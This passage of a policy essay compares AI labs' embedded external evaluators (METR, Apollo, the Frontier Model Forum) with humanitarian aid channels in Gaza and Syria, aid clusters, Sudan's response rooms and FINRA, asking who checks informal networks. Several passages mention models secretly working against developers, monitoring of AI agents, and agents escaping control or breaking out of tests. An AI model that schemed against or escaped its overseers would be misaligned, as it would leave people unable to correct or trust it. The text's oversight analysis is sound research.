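The accord has a public text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August where many of the same companies discussed the government's approach to frontier models, but officials were keeping the rules for those models private.

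### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's external auditors could learn a great deal if companies gave them the "ongoing, employee-like access" that Amodei and Sam Altman had promised in September, including offices, badges and company laptops. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that such audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settled the details and made them public.

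Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but readers of a mild report would have to wonder whether it had found only minor problems or had gone easy on an important client.

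On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, the non-profit testing organisation. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

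METR had already publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November.

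Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners that regulators keep inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners with decades of procedure behind them, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes his advice to treat the findings as results from a pilot. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can require changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

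OpenAI has moved more slowly. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed and had not verified its fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

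On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

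The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ in ways that matter to outsiders.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI authorises |
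| **Publication** | No prior approval | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| **Removals** | Narrow categories; METR can comment | Not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that limits on the published evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

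In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will study only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

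This difference in scope could determine whether evaluators can verify a pause. Evaluators who may examine one training run would probably not notice another elsewhere in the company, just as those in the example could not see into the data centre closed to them. Anthropic's arrangement looks more promising, although six people could still miss a great deal. Neither company has given evaluators the job of enforcing an agreement with its rivals.

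Companies have good reason to limit access, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor or lose them to a thief. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only certain staff can see the most sensitive material. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Stronger security at the evaluator would reduce this risk better than narrowing what it can examine, which also hides information that no thief would want.

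### What rivals have shown each other

Musk's suggestion that labs test one another's models had a precedent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them, but thought OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Both companies had switched off some outer safeguards so that the tests would work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

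This was member verification that outsiders could partly check by running their own tests on the same public models. It is a good way to compare finished products, but neither company examined the other's unreleased models or training, so it could not have exposed a secret training run. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, which may have made both more polite.

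The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers more sensitive material and gives outsiders much less to check. The Forum has described the kinds of information members share, but the full text is not public. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a member did with the exact terms it accepted, such as any deadline for warning other members or any consequence for staying silent.

Members can check more than outsiders can, but not everything. A company that receives a warning about a flaw can test its own model to see whether the warning is accurate, but it can't tell how many other warnings a rival withheld. In November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. The public can't tell how many of them, if any, OpenAI reported through the Forum.

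The Forum's statement that sharing led to safety improvements at member companies also resembles the early claims for the Proliferation Security Initiative. The statement may well be true, but to check it, outsiders would need at least a few examples in which a member received a warning, changed something and probably would not have found the flaw in time on its own.

### What a network could publish without exposing secrets

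Most of what outsiders need would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor.

| Question | What the network could publish | What it could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the members promise?** | Names, duties, deadlines, exceptions and penalties | Technical annexes that describe dangerous methods |
| **Who checks?** | The evaluator, who pays it and its other business with the company | Security arrangements |
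| **What could the evaluator see?** | The systems and periods covered, and any request the company refused | Code, model weights and customer data |
| **Did the members comply?** | A finding on each duty, and whether the evaluator confirmed any repairs | The details of flaws that still need repair |
| **Did the network help?** | Numbers of warnings, responses and failures, with some examples after a delay | Sources, and the names of victims who want privacy |

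An independent evaluator should also be able to say whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely on the companies' own account of what was redacted.

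Publication can make the most candid company look like the most dangerous one, and members may then share less. Common definitions and combined figures for routine warnings would reduce both problems. Published reports would still have to name a company that broke a promise, or customers and governments could not respond.

Some records will have to stay sealed for months or years. When the network seals a record, it can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. When the network releases the record, anyone can compute the code again and compare. The fingerprint of a short text can reveal the text, because people can try likely texts until one matches. Someone worked out the title of Anthropic's cryptography paper from its fingerprint overnight. Adding a long random number to the record before computing the code prevents this, as long as the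 network keeps the number secret until the release. The fingerprint can't show that the record was complete or true when the network sealed it, so an evaluator would have to check that beforehand.

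## Do parallel structures treat everyone alike? Gaza and Syria

A network can keep complete records and still treat people unfairly. Humanitarian aid is a good test case because aid workers already have a clear standard of impartiality, which is to help by need alone. In Gaza in 2025, a new organisation bypassed the UN's aid system and handed out food in a way that shut out many of the people who needed it most. In Syria, aid groups that bypassed the UN's main operation reached people it had largely missed.

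### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF) began distributing food on 27 May 2025, shortly after Israel eased an 11-week blockade on aid. The Trump administration and the Israeli government had supported its creation to replace the UN's aid effort, according to i24NEWS's *US State Department watchdog investigates Gaza Humanitarian Foundation over $30m aid grant*. Private American security and logistics companies moved and guarded the supplies. Israel's main argument for the change was that the UN-led system had let Hamas-led militants loot aid. Hamas denied this, according to The Financial Express's *UN says 875 Palestinians have been killed near Gaza aid sites*.

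The UN said the plan was "inherently unsafe" and broke impartiality rules, according to Gulf Daily News. UN officials also saw it as a "fig leaf" for Israel's war aims, because people who had to travel south for food might not be able to return home. The major aid organisations refused to take part. Jake Wood, the foundation's first executive director, resigned just before distribution began, saying he could not carry out the plan while keeping to humanitarian principles.

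The UN and its partners had used about 400 distribution points across Gaza, while GHF had four. If everyone in Gaza had relied on them equally, each UN point would have served about 5,000 people and each GHF site about 500,000. Shalev and Brennan reported in *Controversial Gaza Humanitarian Foundation to close aid effort* that most of the foundation's sites were in the south, one was in central Gaza, and none was in the north.

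People often had to walk for hours through areas that Israeli forces controlled and then carry a heavy box home. The foundation generally gave food to whoever arrived first, though it later tried some women-only distributions. Suppose there are 500 boxes for 1,000 families, and 200 of the hungriest families have nobody fit enough to make the trip. An agency working from a list of needs would serve those 200 first. If the boxes go to whoever arrives first, those families get nothing.

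By then the old system had a similar problem, though the UN had not planned it. Looters were stripping many of the UN's convoys, and the UN human rights office said Gaza's most vulnerable people could not get any of the looted food (UN News, 2025).

### Deaths near the food sites

From the end of May, the UN human rights office counted Palestinians who died while trying to get food. The first row of the table comes from Gulf Daily News, the second from UN News' *Gaza* (2025) and the third from the United Nations (2025).

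| Count up to | Total deaths | Near GHF sites | Near aid convoys or on their routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 June 2025** | 613 | 509 | 104 |
| **13 July 2025** | 875 | 674 | 201 |
| **31 July 2025** | 1,373 | 859 | 514 |

The office blamed the Israeli military, which it said had shelled and shot people trying to reach the sites. Israel's military said it had fired only warning shots near them, according to Michigan Public (2025). The foundation repeatedly denied any incidents at its sites. It also questioned the UN's numbers, DW reported. Israel did not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently, so outsiders had trouble checking either account.

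The denial and the UN's count partly cover different places, because the UN included deaths in the area around a site. Whether soldiers shoot at the gate or on the road to it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to go.

The table also shows that the danger extended beyond the foundation's sites. Of the further 498 deaths the UN recorded between 13 and 31 July, only 185 (37%) were near GHF sites. Hungry crowds were also gathering around the few UN trucks. The counts show that people risked their lives to use either system, but not which system was deadlier per meal delivered.

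### The foundation's defence and closure

GHF stopped distributing food when a ceasefire began on 10 October 2025 and closed permanently on 24 November. Its director, John Acree, said it had shown "there's a better way to deliver aid to Gazans", according to PBS's *U.S.-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation shutters operations*. The foundation said it had delivered 187 million meals. Dawn's *Disputed Gaza aid distributor backed by US and Israel ends operations* (2025) puts this at less than one meal a day for each of Gaza's two million people. Over the 136 days before the ceasefire, the average is about 0.7 meals per person per day. That is a lot of food, but we can't tell from the total who ate it.

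The evidence on theft is mixed. *New York Times raskrinkao Izrael*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, relays a New York Times report in which Israeli military officials said they had no proof that Hamas systematically stole from the UN. They thought the UN's system had been the most reliable way to get food to civilians. The article also cites a Reuters report on a US government review of 156 cases of lost or stolen US-funded supplies. The review found no allegation that Hamas had benefited directly.

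A later American investigation supports part of Israel's complaint. *Federal probe reveals how Hamas bullies and coerces Gaza aid groups* (Kredo, 2026) describes a confidential report by the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development. Hamas officials had ordered one aid group to support particular families and threatened to have the police shut it down if it refused. The inspector general did not suspect the aid groups of wrongdoing. But choosing families on an armed group's orders violates the principle of impartiality, even if no aid is stolen.

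The UN-led system therefore needed protection from Hamas. GHF offered some by putting armed contractors around the food, but people had to cross land controlled by Israel's military to reach it. This arrangement reduced Hamas's influence over who ate and increased Israel's.

The foundation left its work to other aid groups and the Israel-based Civil-Military Coordination Center, according to *After 187 Million Meals Delivered, Gaza Humanitarian Foundation Announces End to Mission* (Allen, 2025). The ceasefire plan barred institutions associated with Israel or Hamas from distributing aid. But Israel still decided which groups could work in Gaza. In December it said it would suspend more than two dozen, including Doctors Without Borders (MSF), for failing to meet new vetting rules, according to *Israel says it will halt operations of several humanitarian organizations in Gaza* (The Philadelphia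 Inquirer, 2025).

In 2026, people familiar with the matter said the US State Department's inspector general was investigating how GHF had spent a $30 million American grant. Investigators were reportedly looking at the prices it paid, and one source told the Financial Times that the foundation had paid much more for food than the United States previously had in the region. A GHF spokesperson said the foundation had bought most of its food locally at reasonable prices and did not know of any inquiry. The inspector general's office would not confirm one. A year after the first distributions, MSF's *Violence and killings at Gaza's food distribution points leave survivors suffering* reported that the charity was still treating people injured near the sites.

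### Two routes into Syria

When Syria's civil war began in 2011, the UN ran its aid operation from Damascus with the government's permission. Each convoy needed a request to the foreign ministry 72 hours ahead, then letters from the Syrian Arab Red Crescent and the social affairs ministry, and another from the health ministry if it carried medicine. The Syria Campaign, an advocacy group, described this process in a 2016 report that the White Helmets and several opposition councils also signed. The group was not neutral, but its report drew partly on the UN's own figures.

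The government used these permissions to decide who received aid. In 2015 the UN asked 113 times to send convoys across the front lines to besieged or hard-to-reach areas. Officials ignored almost three quarters of the requests, and just over one in ten led to a delivery. In May 2016 they allowed a convoy with baby milk and medical supplies to go to Daraya, a besieged town that had received no food aid since 2012. Soldiers stopped it on the way and demanded that the UN remove the milk and medical supplies, and the trucks turned back.

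From about 2012, Syrian groups and members of the diaspora brought supplies and money across the border from Turkey into areas the government had lost, without permission from Damascus. International charities, which also lacked permission, then joined them, as Smith (2024) recounts in *Adapting Humanitarian Coordination*.

Aid groups kept much of their cross-border work in Syria quiet to protect their staff, according to Spokane Public Radio's *In Defiance of Damascus, Aid Goes Cross-Border to Rebel-Held Areas* (2014). Syria's government called unapproved deliveries a "pretext to aggression". The groups shared information through a forum in southern Turkey, but not every group belonged to it. ICVA and InterAction, two networks of aid organisations, found on a visit that the forum had no direct link to the aid operation in Damascus. Two groups could therefore plan for the same town without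 knowing about each other.

The UN did not join them for about three years. It publicly questioned whether it could legally cross the border without Syria's consent, and the government had threatened to expel it from Damascus if it did. Suppose the UN could feed 4 million people from Damascus and another million from Turkey. Using both routes would feed more people on average only if the chance of expulsion was below 25%. A charity with no office in Damascus did not face this trade-off. That is a good reason to have more than one channel, because an organisation that depends on a government's permission can leave the forbidden work to others.

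The calculation is also flawed because it gives every meal equal weight, whereas an impartial agency should give priority to people who are starving.

### Resolution 2165 and who received aid

By July 2014, more than 10 million Syrians needed help. Australia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that only 1% of people in hard-to-reach areas were getting aid. On 14 July, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2165, which let UN agencies and their partners use four border crossings after notifying Damascus, without waiting for its consent. Two of the crossings were from Turkey, one from Iraq and one from Jordan. The Oxford research institute ELAC (2022) calls the step unprecedented.

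Resolution 2165 told the warring parties in Syria to allow aid "on the basis of United Nations assessments of need" (full text in United Nations, *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)*, 2014). It also set up a team of UN monitors to watch the trucks being loaded and confirm that they carried only humanitarian supplies. Syria could not block the trucks, and it could no longer plausibly claim that nobody had checked them for weapons. The authorisation lasted 180 days, after which the Council had to renew it.

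In April 2016, 88% of the food aid that the UN sent from Damascus went to government areas, according to The Syria Campaign. The share falls to 71.5% when cross-border food is included. If all the cross-border food went to areas outside government control, it made up only about 19% of the total but about two thirds of what those areas received.

A fair share of the food for areas outside government control would have been roughly a third, rather than half, since about 4.6 million of the 13.5 million Syrians in need (34%) lived in places the UN classed as hard to reach. Areas outside government control received 12% of the food sent from Damascus, but 28.5% of the total sent from Damascus and across the border. The comparison is rough, because hard-to-reach areas did not match the front lines exactly and people there were often in greater need, but it suggests that the cross-border route brought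 the distribution of food much closer to need.

Other evidence supports this. The UN's migration agency (IOM, 2016) reported that 31% of the people who received its household goods between July 2014 and August 2016 got them through cross-border operations. Its staff directly monitored distributions that reached about half of all recipients. In Damascus, World Food Programme staff made only a quarter of the monitoring visits they had planned between July 2013 and March 2014.

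The new route also had a slow start. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Scientific American's *In Syria, Considering the Unintended Impact of Emergency Food Aid* thought early food deliveries had reached at most 300,000 of the nearly 2 million people the UN had hoped to help. In a passage quoted by The Syria Campaign, Sida, Trombetta and Panero's *Evaluation of OCHA response to the Syria crisis* (2016) found no "step-change" in the scale of the operation. UN agencies in Damascus had been slow to use the crossings because they wanted to protect their relationship with the government. Trucks from Turkey also could not get past the soldiers surrounding besieged towns. In an average month in 2015, the UN reached only 1.4% of the people it counted as under siege and in need.

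The aid groups working from Turkey also had to deal with armed factions, but no single party could decide where all the aid went. Opposition groups held the Syrian side of the crossings, and Smith reports that several parties to the war diverted aid. In 2017 Turkey, which had sent its own troops into northern Syria, expelled some international charities.

### What happened when the authorisation lapsed

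The Council had to keep renewing its permission, which gave Russia, Syria's ally, repeated chances to narrow it. By 2020 only one of the four crossings, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, was left. In July 2023 Switzerland and Brazil proposed keeping it open for nine more months. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the proposal, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes.

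Two days later, Syria offered to let the UN use the crossing for six months if it stopped communicating with groups Syria called terrorists and let the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution. The UN's humanitarian office called both conditions unacceptable, according to The Star's *UN raises concerns over Syria aid route from Turkey, cites 'unacceptable issues'* (2023). The first would have kept aid workers from talking to the people who controlled the area. The second was also impractical because neither organisation was working there.

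The UN and Damascus reached a deal in August. Revise and El Husseini (2023) reported that aid groups still worried about giving the Syrian authorities any part in the process. The first UN convoy to use Bab al-Hawa after the lapse crossed on 19 September with 17 trucks, according to AFP's *UN aid deliveries resume via rebel-held Syria border crossing* (2023). Bab al-Hawa, the main route, had been closed to the UN for ten weeks, but some UN aid continued through two other crossings that Syria had opened after an earthquake in February.

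When the trucks returned, Damascus could refuse to renew its permission, and the Council's monitors no longer had a mandate to check cargo at Bab al-Hawa. *Post-Earthquake Perspective*, a study by the humanitarian data organisation iMMAP, concluded that the new arrangement had expanded the government's influence over cross-border aid. Damascus had renewed its permission once by early 2024, and the Assad government fell that December.

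Charities kept crossing without permission. TIMEP's *The New Cross-Border Predicament in Syria* (2023) sets out the legal case for this, which is that a private charity is not a state entity and uses no force, and that the authorities on both sides of the border had generally accepted the aid. Charities had already managed without the UN in the northeast, where UN coordination stopped abruptly after the Council closed the crossing from Iraq in January 2020. A forum of aid groups took over much of the planning and information-sharing, and the work continued despite trouble exchanging data and meeting in person.

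### Three questions that separate the cases

GHF and the charities in Turkey both bypassed an official system, so the bypass alone cannot explain why they treated people so differently. It helps to ask who funded and controlled each channel, whether a party to the conflict set its terms, and whether anyone assessed need independently.

| | **Funding and control** | **Influence of the warring parties** | **Assessment of need** |
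|---|---|---|---|
| **GHF** | US grant and undisclosed sources; private contractors | Israel controlled the surrounding land | No independent assessment decided who got food |
| **UN aid from Damascus** | Many governments; UN agencies | Syria approved each convoy | UN staff, with limited access |
| **Charities crossing from Turkey** | Governments and the diaspora; many separate groups | Armed groups controlled local access | The charities and their Syrian partners |
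| **UN aid under Resolution 2165** | Many governments; UN agencies and charities | Syria received notice but had no veto | UN staff and partners |
| **UN aid through Bab al-Hawa after the lapse** | Many governments; UN agencies and charities | Syria could withdraw its consent | UN staff and partners, without the Council's cargo monitors |

Funding explains the least, because the United States paid for GHF and was also a major donor to the work in Syria, where it supported part of the opposition. But the charities in Turkey had many donors and were independent of one another, so if one charity neglected a town for political reasons, another might still go there.

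The second question matters more, because any warring party that could block a delivery could use food as a weapon. Official UN status did not prevent this in Damascus. Independent assessment helps to expose such abuse. If UN staff report that 34% of the people in need live in an area that receives only 12% of the food, outsiders can see that something is wrong. But in Daraya, the hunger was known and food trucks still could not get through.

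The cross-border groups in Syria added a second route while the UN kept working from Damascus, so each could fill some of the other's gaps. GHF's backers, by contrast, wanted it to replace the UN's effort in Gaza, so people who could not reach GHF's sites had fewer alternatives.

### Who pays, who is admitted and who defines the risk?

For AI networks, the three questions become who pays, who is admitted and who defines the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it, and Demis Hassabis expected industry to pay for most of the testing body he proposed. Industry money doesn't necessarily make a standard unfair, but a tester funded by a few companies has a reason to go easy on them. A fee paid by every developer to a public body would weaken that incentive.

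Admission decides whose objections count, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without Meta and many open-model developers.

The authority's founders would also define the risk. Suppose two models give the same amount of help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but only one can be downloaded. An impartial standard could still treat them differently, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But if the standard covered the risk of copying and ignored the chance that a company's own agents would break out of a test, it would burden the founders' competitors most. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI could expose that omission through an outside assessment, although it cannot make a company hand over a model.

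Like the UN in Damascus, official testers can be denied access by a government. When the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, Britain had no other way to get them, unlike an aid convoy that can use another border crossing.

The comparison with people waiting for food fails in an important respect, because AI companies have money and lawyers and create much of the risk themselves. A hungry family left out of a distribution always loses, but a company left out of a safety network may be glad to avoid the costs. In some ways the companies are closer to the armed groups at the crossings, since they control access to what others need to inspect. The people most like aid recipients are members of the public who could be harmed by AI, and they belong to none of these networks, so a network could treat every company alike and still leave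 the public badly protected.

Need is also easier to measure in a famine, where health workers can check whether a child is malnourished by putting a tape around the child's arm. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will escape its developer's control, so two honest assessors may rank the same dangers differently. An AI network that wanted outsiders to believe it was impartial would have to publish its reasons for ranking one danger above another and let developers outside the network challenge them.

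## Who answers for an informal network?

A developer's challenge to a network's ranking of dangers will achieve nothing unless someone in the network has to reply. Bovens's definition of accountability does not specify who should be able to demand that reply. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) set out two possible answers. One is that an organisation should answer to whoever gave it its power, such as the governments that fund an aid agency, and the other is that it should answer to the people its decisions affect, such as families waiting for food. An agency can satisfy its funders for years while the families have no way to complain.

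### The UN's chain of command for aid

Hundreds of aid groups may arrive after a large disaster, and none has to obey another. After difficult responses to the war in Darfur and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the UN and its partners divided aid into sectors called clusters, such as health, shelter and water, and gave each one a lead agency. In Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, the UN children's agency, UNICEF, led the work on water and sanitation. A lead agency finds out what people need, calls meetings, draws up plans and reports on progress. If nobody else fills a serious gap, the lead agency should fill it or help find the money to do so.

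The formal lines of accountability are clear. The humanitarian coordinator, a UN official in the affected country, chooses the lead agencies and can replace one that does badly. The coordinator answers to the head of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, who answers to the Secretary-General and, through the Secretary-General, to the UN's member states.

Heath (2013), in *Managing the ‘Republic of NGOs’*, argues that this loose system has real power over people in a disaster, because the choice of a lead agency affects how they live. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), which led the work on Haiti's camps for displaced people, had a reputation for practicality and for not telling governments what to do. Critics accused it of failing to stop the government from closing camps, and even of helping with some evictions. Heath is not sure that another agency would have acted differently,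 but thinks IOM's outlook probably contributed to what happened.

A lead agency's choice of standards can also do harm. In Chad, the water cluster used international standards for how much water each person should receive. Some aid groups found that meeting these standards strained the local supply and made conflicts worse, but the lead agency resisted requests to adapt them. Donors can add to a lead agency's power. In Uganda, the European Commission's aid office would fund groups only if their proposals fit into the clusters' plans.

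The people affected had little say. Haitian advocates complained that clusters held meetings in languages only foreign workers spoke. Others said the group working on sexual violence refused to let grassroots women's organisations participate meaningfully in planning. In December 2010 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights told Haiti to make sure such organisations could take part.

The formal controls did little to correct these problems. Many coordinators also ran the UN's development work in the country or had duties in a peacekeeping mission, and some lacked the time or knowledge to supervise the clusters. OCHA could not closely manage so many coordinators from New York. A 2010 evaluation found that lead agencies were only minimally accountable to the coordinator in all but one of the countries it studied. Only 26% of the people it surveyed had seen a lead agency step in as a last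 resort.

The evaluators saw more promise in aid groups that monitored one another. Heath thinks most of this was only peer pressure, and that groups had good reason to keep quiet about one another's failures. Suppose two charities each raise $100 million a year, and the first exposes a failure by the second. The second loses $10 million in donations, of which $2 million goes to the first. If the second then exposes a failure by the first, with the same effect, each ends up $8 million worse off.

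Some large charities tried to overcome this outside the clusters. They formed groups of three, in which two charities reviewed the third, and hired a consultant to discourage collusion. But they kept the detailed reports private and removed almost every reference to a particular charity's failures from the public summary. They started only three rounds of reviews in about a decade.

Clusters in the Kivu region of the Democratic Republic of Congo did better. They sent one another recommendations and followed them up at a joint meeting. They also had a strong UN office nearby and more money than clusters elsewhere in the country. Little of what they learned reached the capital.

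Heath would build on Kivu's example. Local clusters would write precise rules, depart from them when following them did harm, and report the results so that clusters elsewhere could learn from them. UN officials would stop supervising the substance of the work and instead make sure groups disclosed information and let local people take part. This would suit aid groups that value their independence, but it would depend entirely on the participation of disaster victims, which the clusters had repeatedly failed to achieve.

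### What aid groups found outside the UN-led system

Most of Heath's evidence comes from the clusters' first few years, but some of the problems have lasted. In a 2024 study for the aid network ICVA, Smith reports that the UN-led system still applies accountability "selectively or minimally at times". He adds that even strict controls may serve aid donors better than recipients.

Smith used interviews and other data to study coordination in Syria, Nigeria, Sudan and Myanmar. Some aid groups there had formal networks with paid staff, while others relied on volunteers who stayed out of sight for their own safety. Local networks could often act faster and knew the area better. They also tended to have closer ties to the people they served, who could put informal pressure on them.

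The networks had no equivalent of the UN's chain of command, and many depended on trust between their members. Smith warns that such networks can fragment the response, and that competing groups may accept worse and worse terms from armed authorities in return for access. Publicity can also harm a network that works only because few people know about it. The networks plausibly had closer ties to communities, but Smith describes better accountability as a potential benefit and does not measure it.

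A second ICVA study, *Coordination in Transition* (Holland, 2025), looked at what happened after UN-led clusters closed or gave way to national ones. Holland interviewed 34 people, mostly in Iraq and Indonesia. Iraq's clusters closed in 2022 after eight years. Each had planned its own closure, but nobody had an overall plan for what would follow. Several groups kept meeting but mostly lost contact with one another. The forum that represented aid charities dissolved the next year, so the charities no longer had joint representation with donors and the government.

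Indonesia's government took over more gradually. It passed a disaster law in 2007 and set up its own clusters in 2014, each under a ministry or national agency. After an earthquake and tsunami hit Central Sulawesi in 2018, it required international organisations to deliver aid through local ones. Indonesian charities also had their own money, much of it from public donations and *zakat*, the giving that Islam requires of Muslims who can afford it. In late 2025, national civil society groups became co-chairs of the main forum for coordinating aid.

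Holland's comparison suggests that ending international leadership helps local groups only if they have money and someone takes responsibility for the whole response. But Indonesia mostly faced natural disasters and Iraq had been through a war, which may explain much of the difference. Holland also interviewed no one from small local groups, so the study offers little evidence on whether ordinary people found it easier to get answers.

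### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

Sudan provides a more detailed example of accountability between neighbours. The army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023, and most foreign aid workers soon left the capital, Khartoum. Volunteers organised Emergency Response Rooms in their neighbourhoods to run communal kitchens, support clinics, repair water supplies and help people escape. Many had belonged to the resistance committees that led protests against military rule, and they also drew on *nafeer*, a Sudanese tradition of communal work. The rooms spread to most of the country, and in 2025 they won the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize.

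A local room usually starts with what its volunteers see and hear. They agree on a plan, such as two weeks of meals at a kitchen, and send a budget to a committee that covers a larger area, where volunteers from different rooms divide the available money. Much of it arrives through a mobile banking app, because cash is scarce and the war has closed many bank branches. Afterwards the local room reports what it bought and how many people it helped, with receipts or photographs where it can get them. Many rooms also post about their work on social media.

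The volunteers answer largely to people who can see the results. If a kitchen gets money for 500 meals and serves 300, people in the queue, who may know the volunteers personally, are likely to notice, and the larger committee can stop sending money. The private contractors at the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's sites, by contrast, did not live among the people they served.

Closeness also has drawbacks. A hungry family may not want to accuse the people who feed it, and newcomers from another part of the country may not know whom to ask. Women set up their own response rooms in several areas, partly because their needs got too little attention in the general ones.

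Foreign donors want a different kind of accountability. They usually give to registered organisations with audited accounts, and may require names to be checked against sanctions lists. Most of the rooms are not registered. Registration would mean dealing with authorities on one side of the war, and a list of volunteers could endanger everyone on it. Both sides have detained volunteers and accused them of helping the enemy. Some donors have therefore paid registered charities, which pass small grants to the rooms and take responsibility for the accounts.

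The checks can still cost too much. A $1,000 check is 0.1% of a $1 million grant but 25% of a $4,000 grant for one kitchen. Checking a sample is cheaper. Suppose a donor funds 200 kitchens and 20 of them exaggerate how many meals they serve. An inspector who visits 20 kitchens at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that exaggerates, as long as a visit reveals the problem. The visits would cost 2.5% of the grant money, compared with 25% for checking every kitchen. They would not catch every kitchen that exaggerated, but they would give the donor a fair idea of how common exaggeration was.

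Donors have no matching duty to explain themselves to the kitchens. The Trump administration froze American foreign aid in January 2025, and within weeks volunteers told the BBC that more than 1,100 communal kitchens had closed. The people who had eaten there could not appeal to anyone.

### What FINRA has and the AI companies' plan lacks

The AI companies chose a much more formal model for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation that American brokerage firms pay for through fees. It writes rules for them, examines their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. Several public controls support and limit these powers:

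- **Compulsory membership.** Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that leaves or that FINRA expels loses most of its business.
- **A statute.** In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members if they registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The law requires their rules to protect investors and provide fair disciplinary procedures.
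- **Review of rules.** FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them before they take effect.
- **Review of penalties.** A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The US Constitution may require government review of a private regulator's decisions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation could not have such power without government review.

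FINRA's controls do not ensure that it does its job well. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud before he confessed in 2008, although both had examined his firm. But Congress and the public knew whom to question afterwards, and both organisations had to explain what they had missed.

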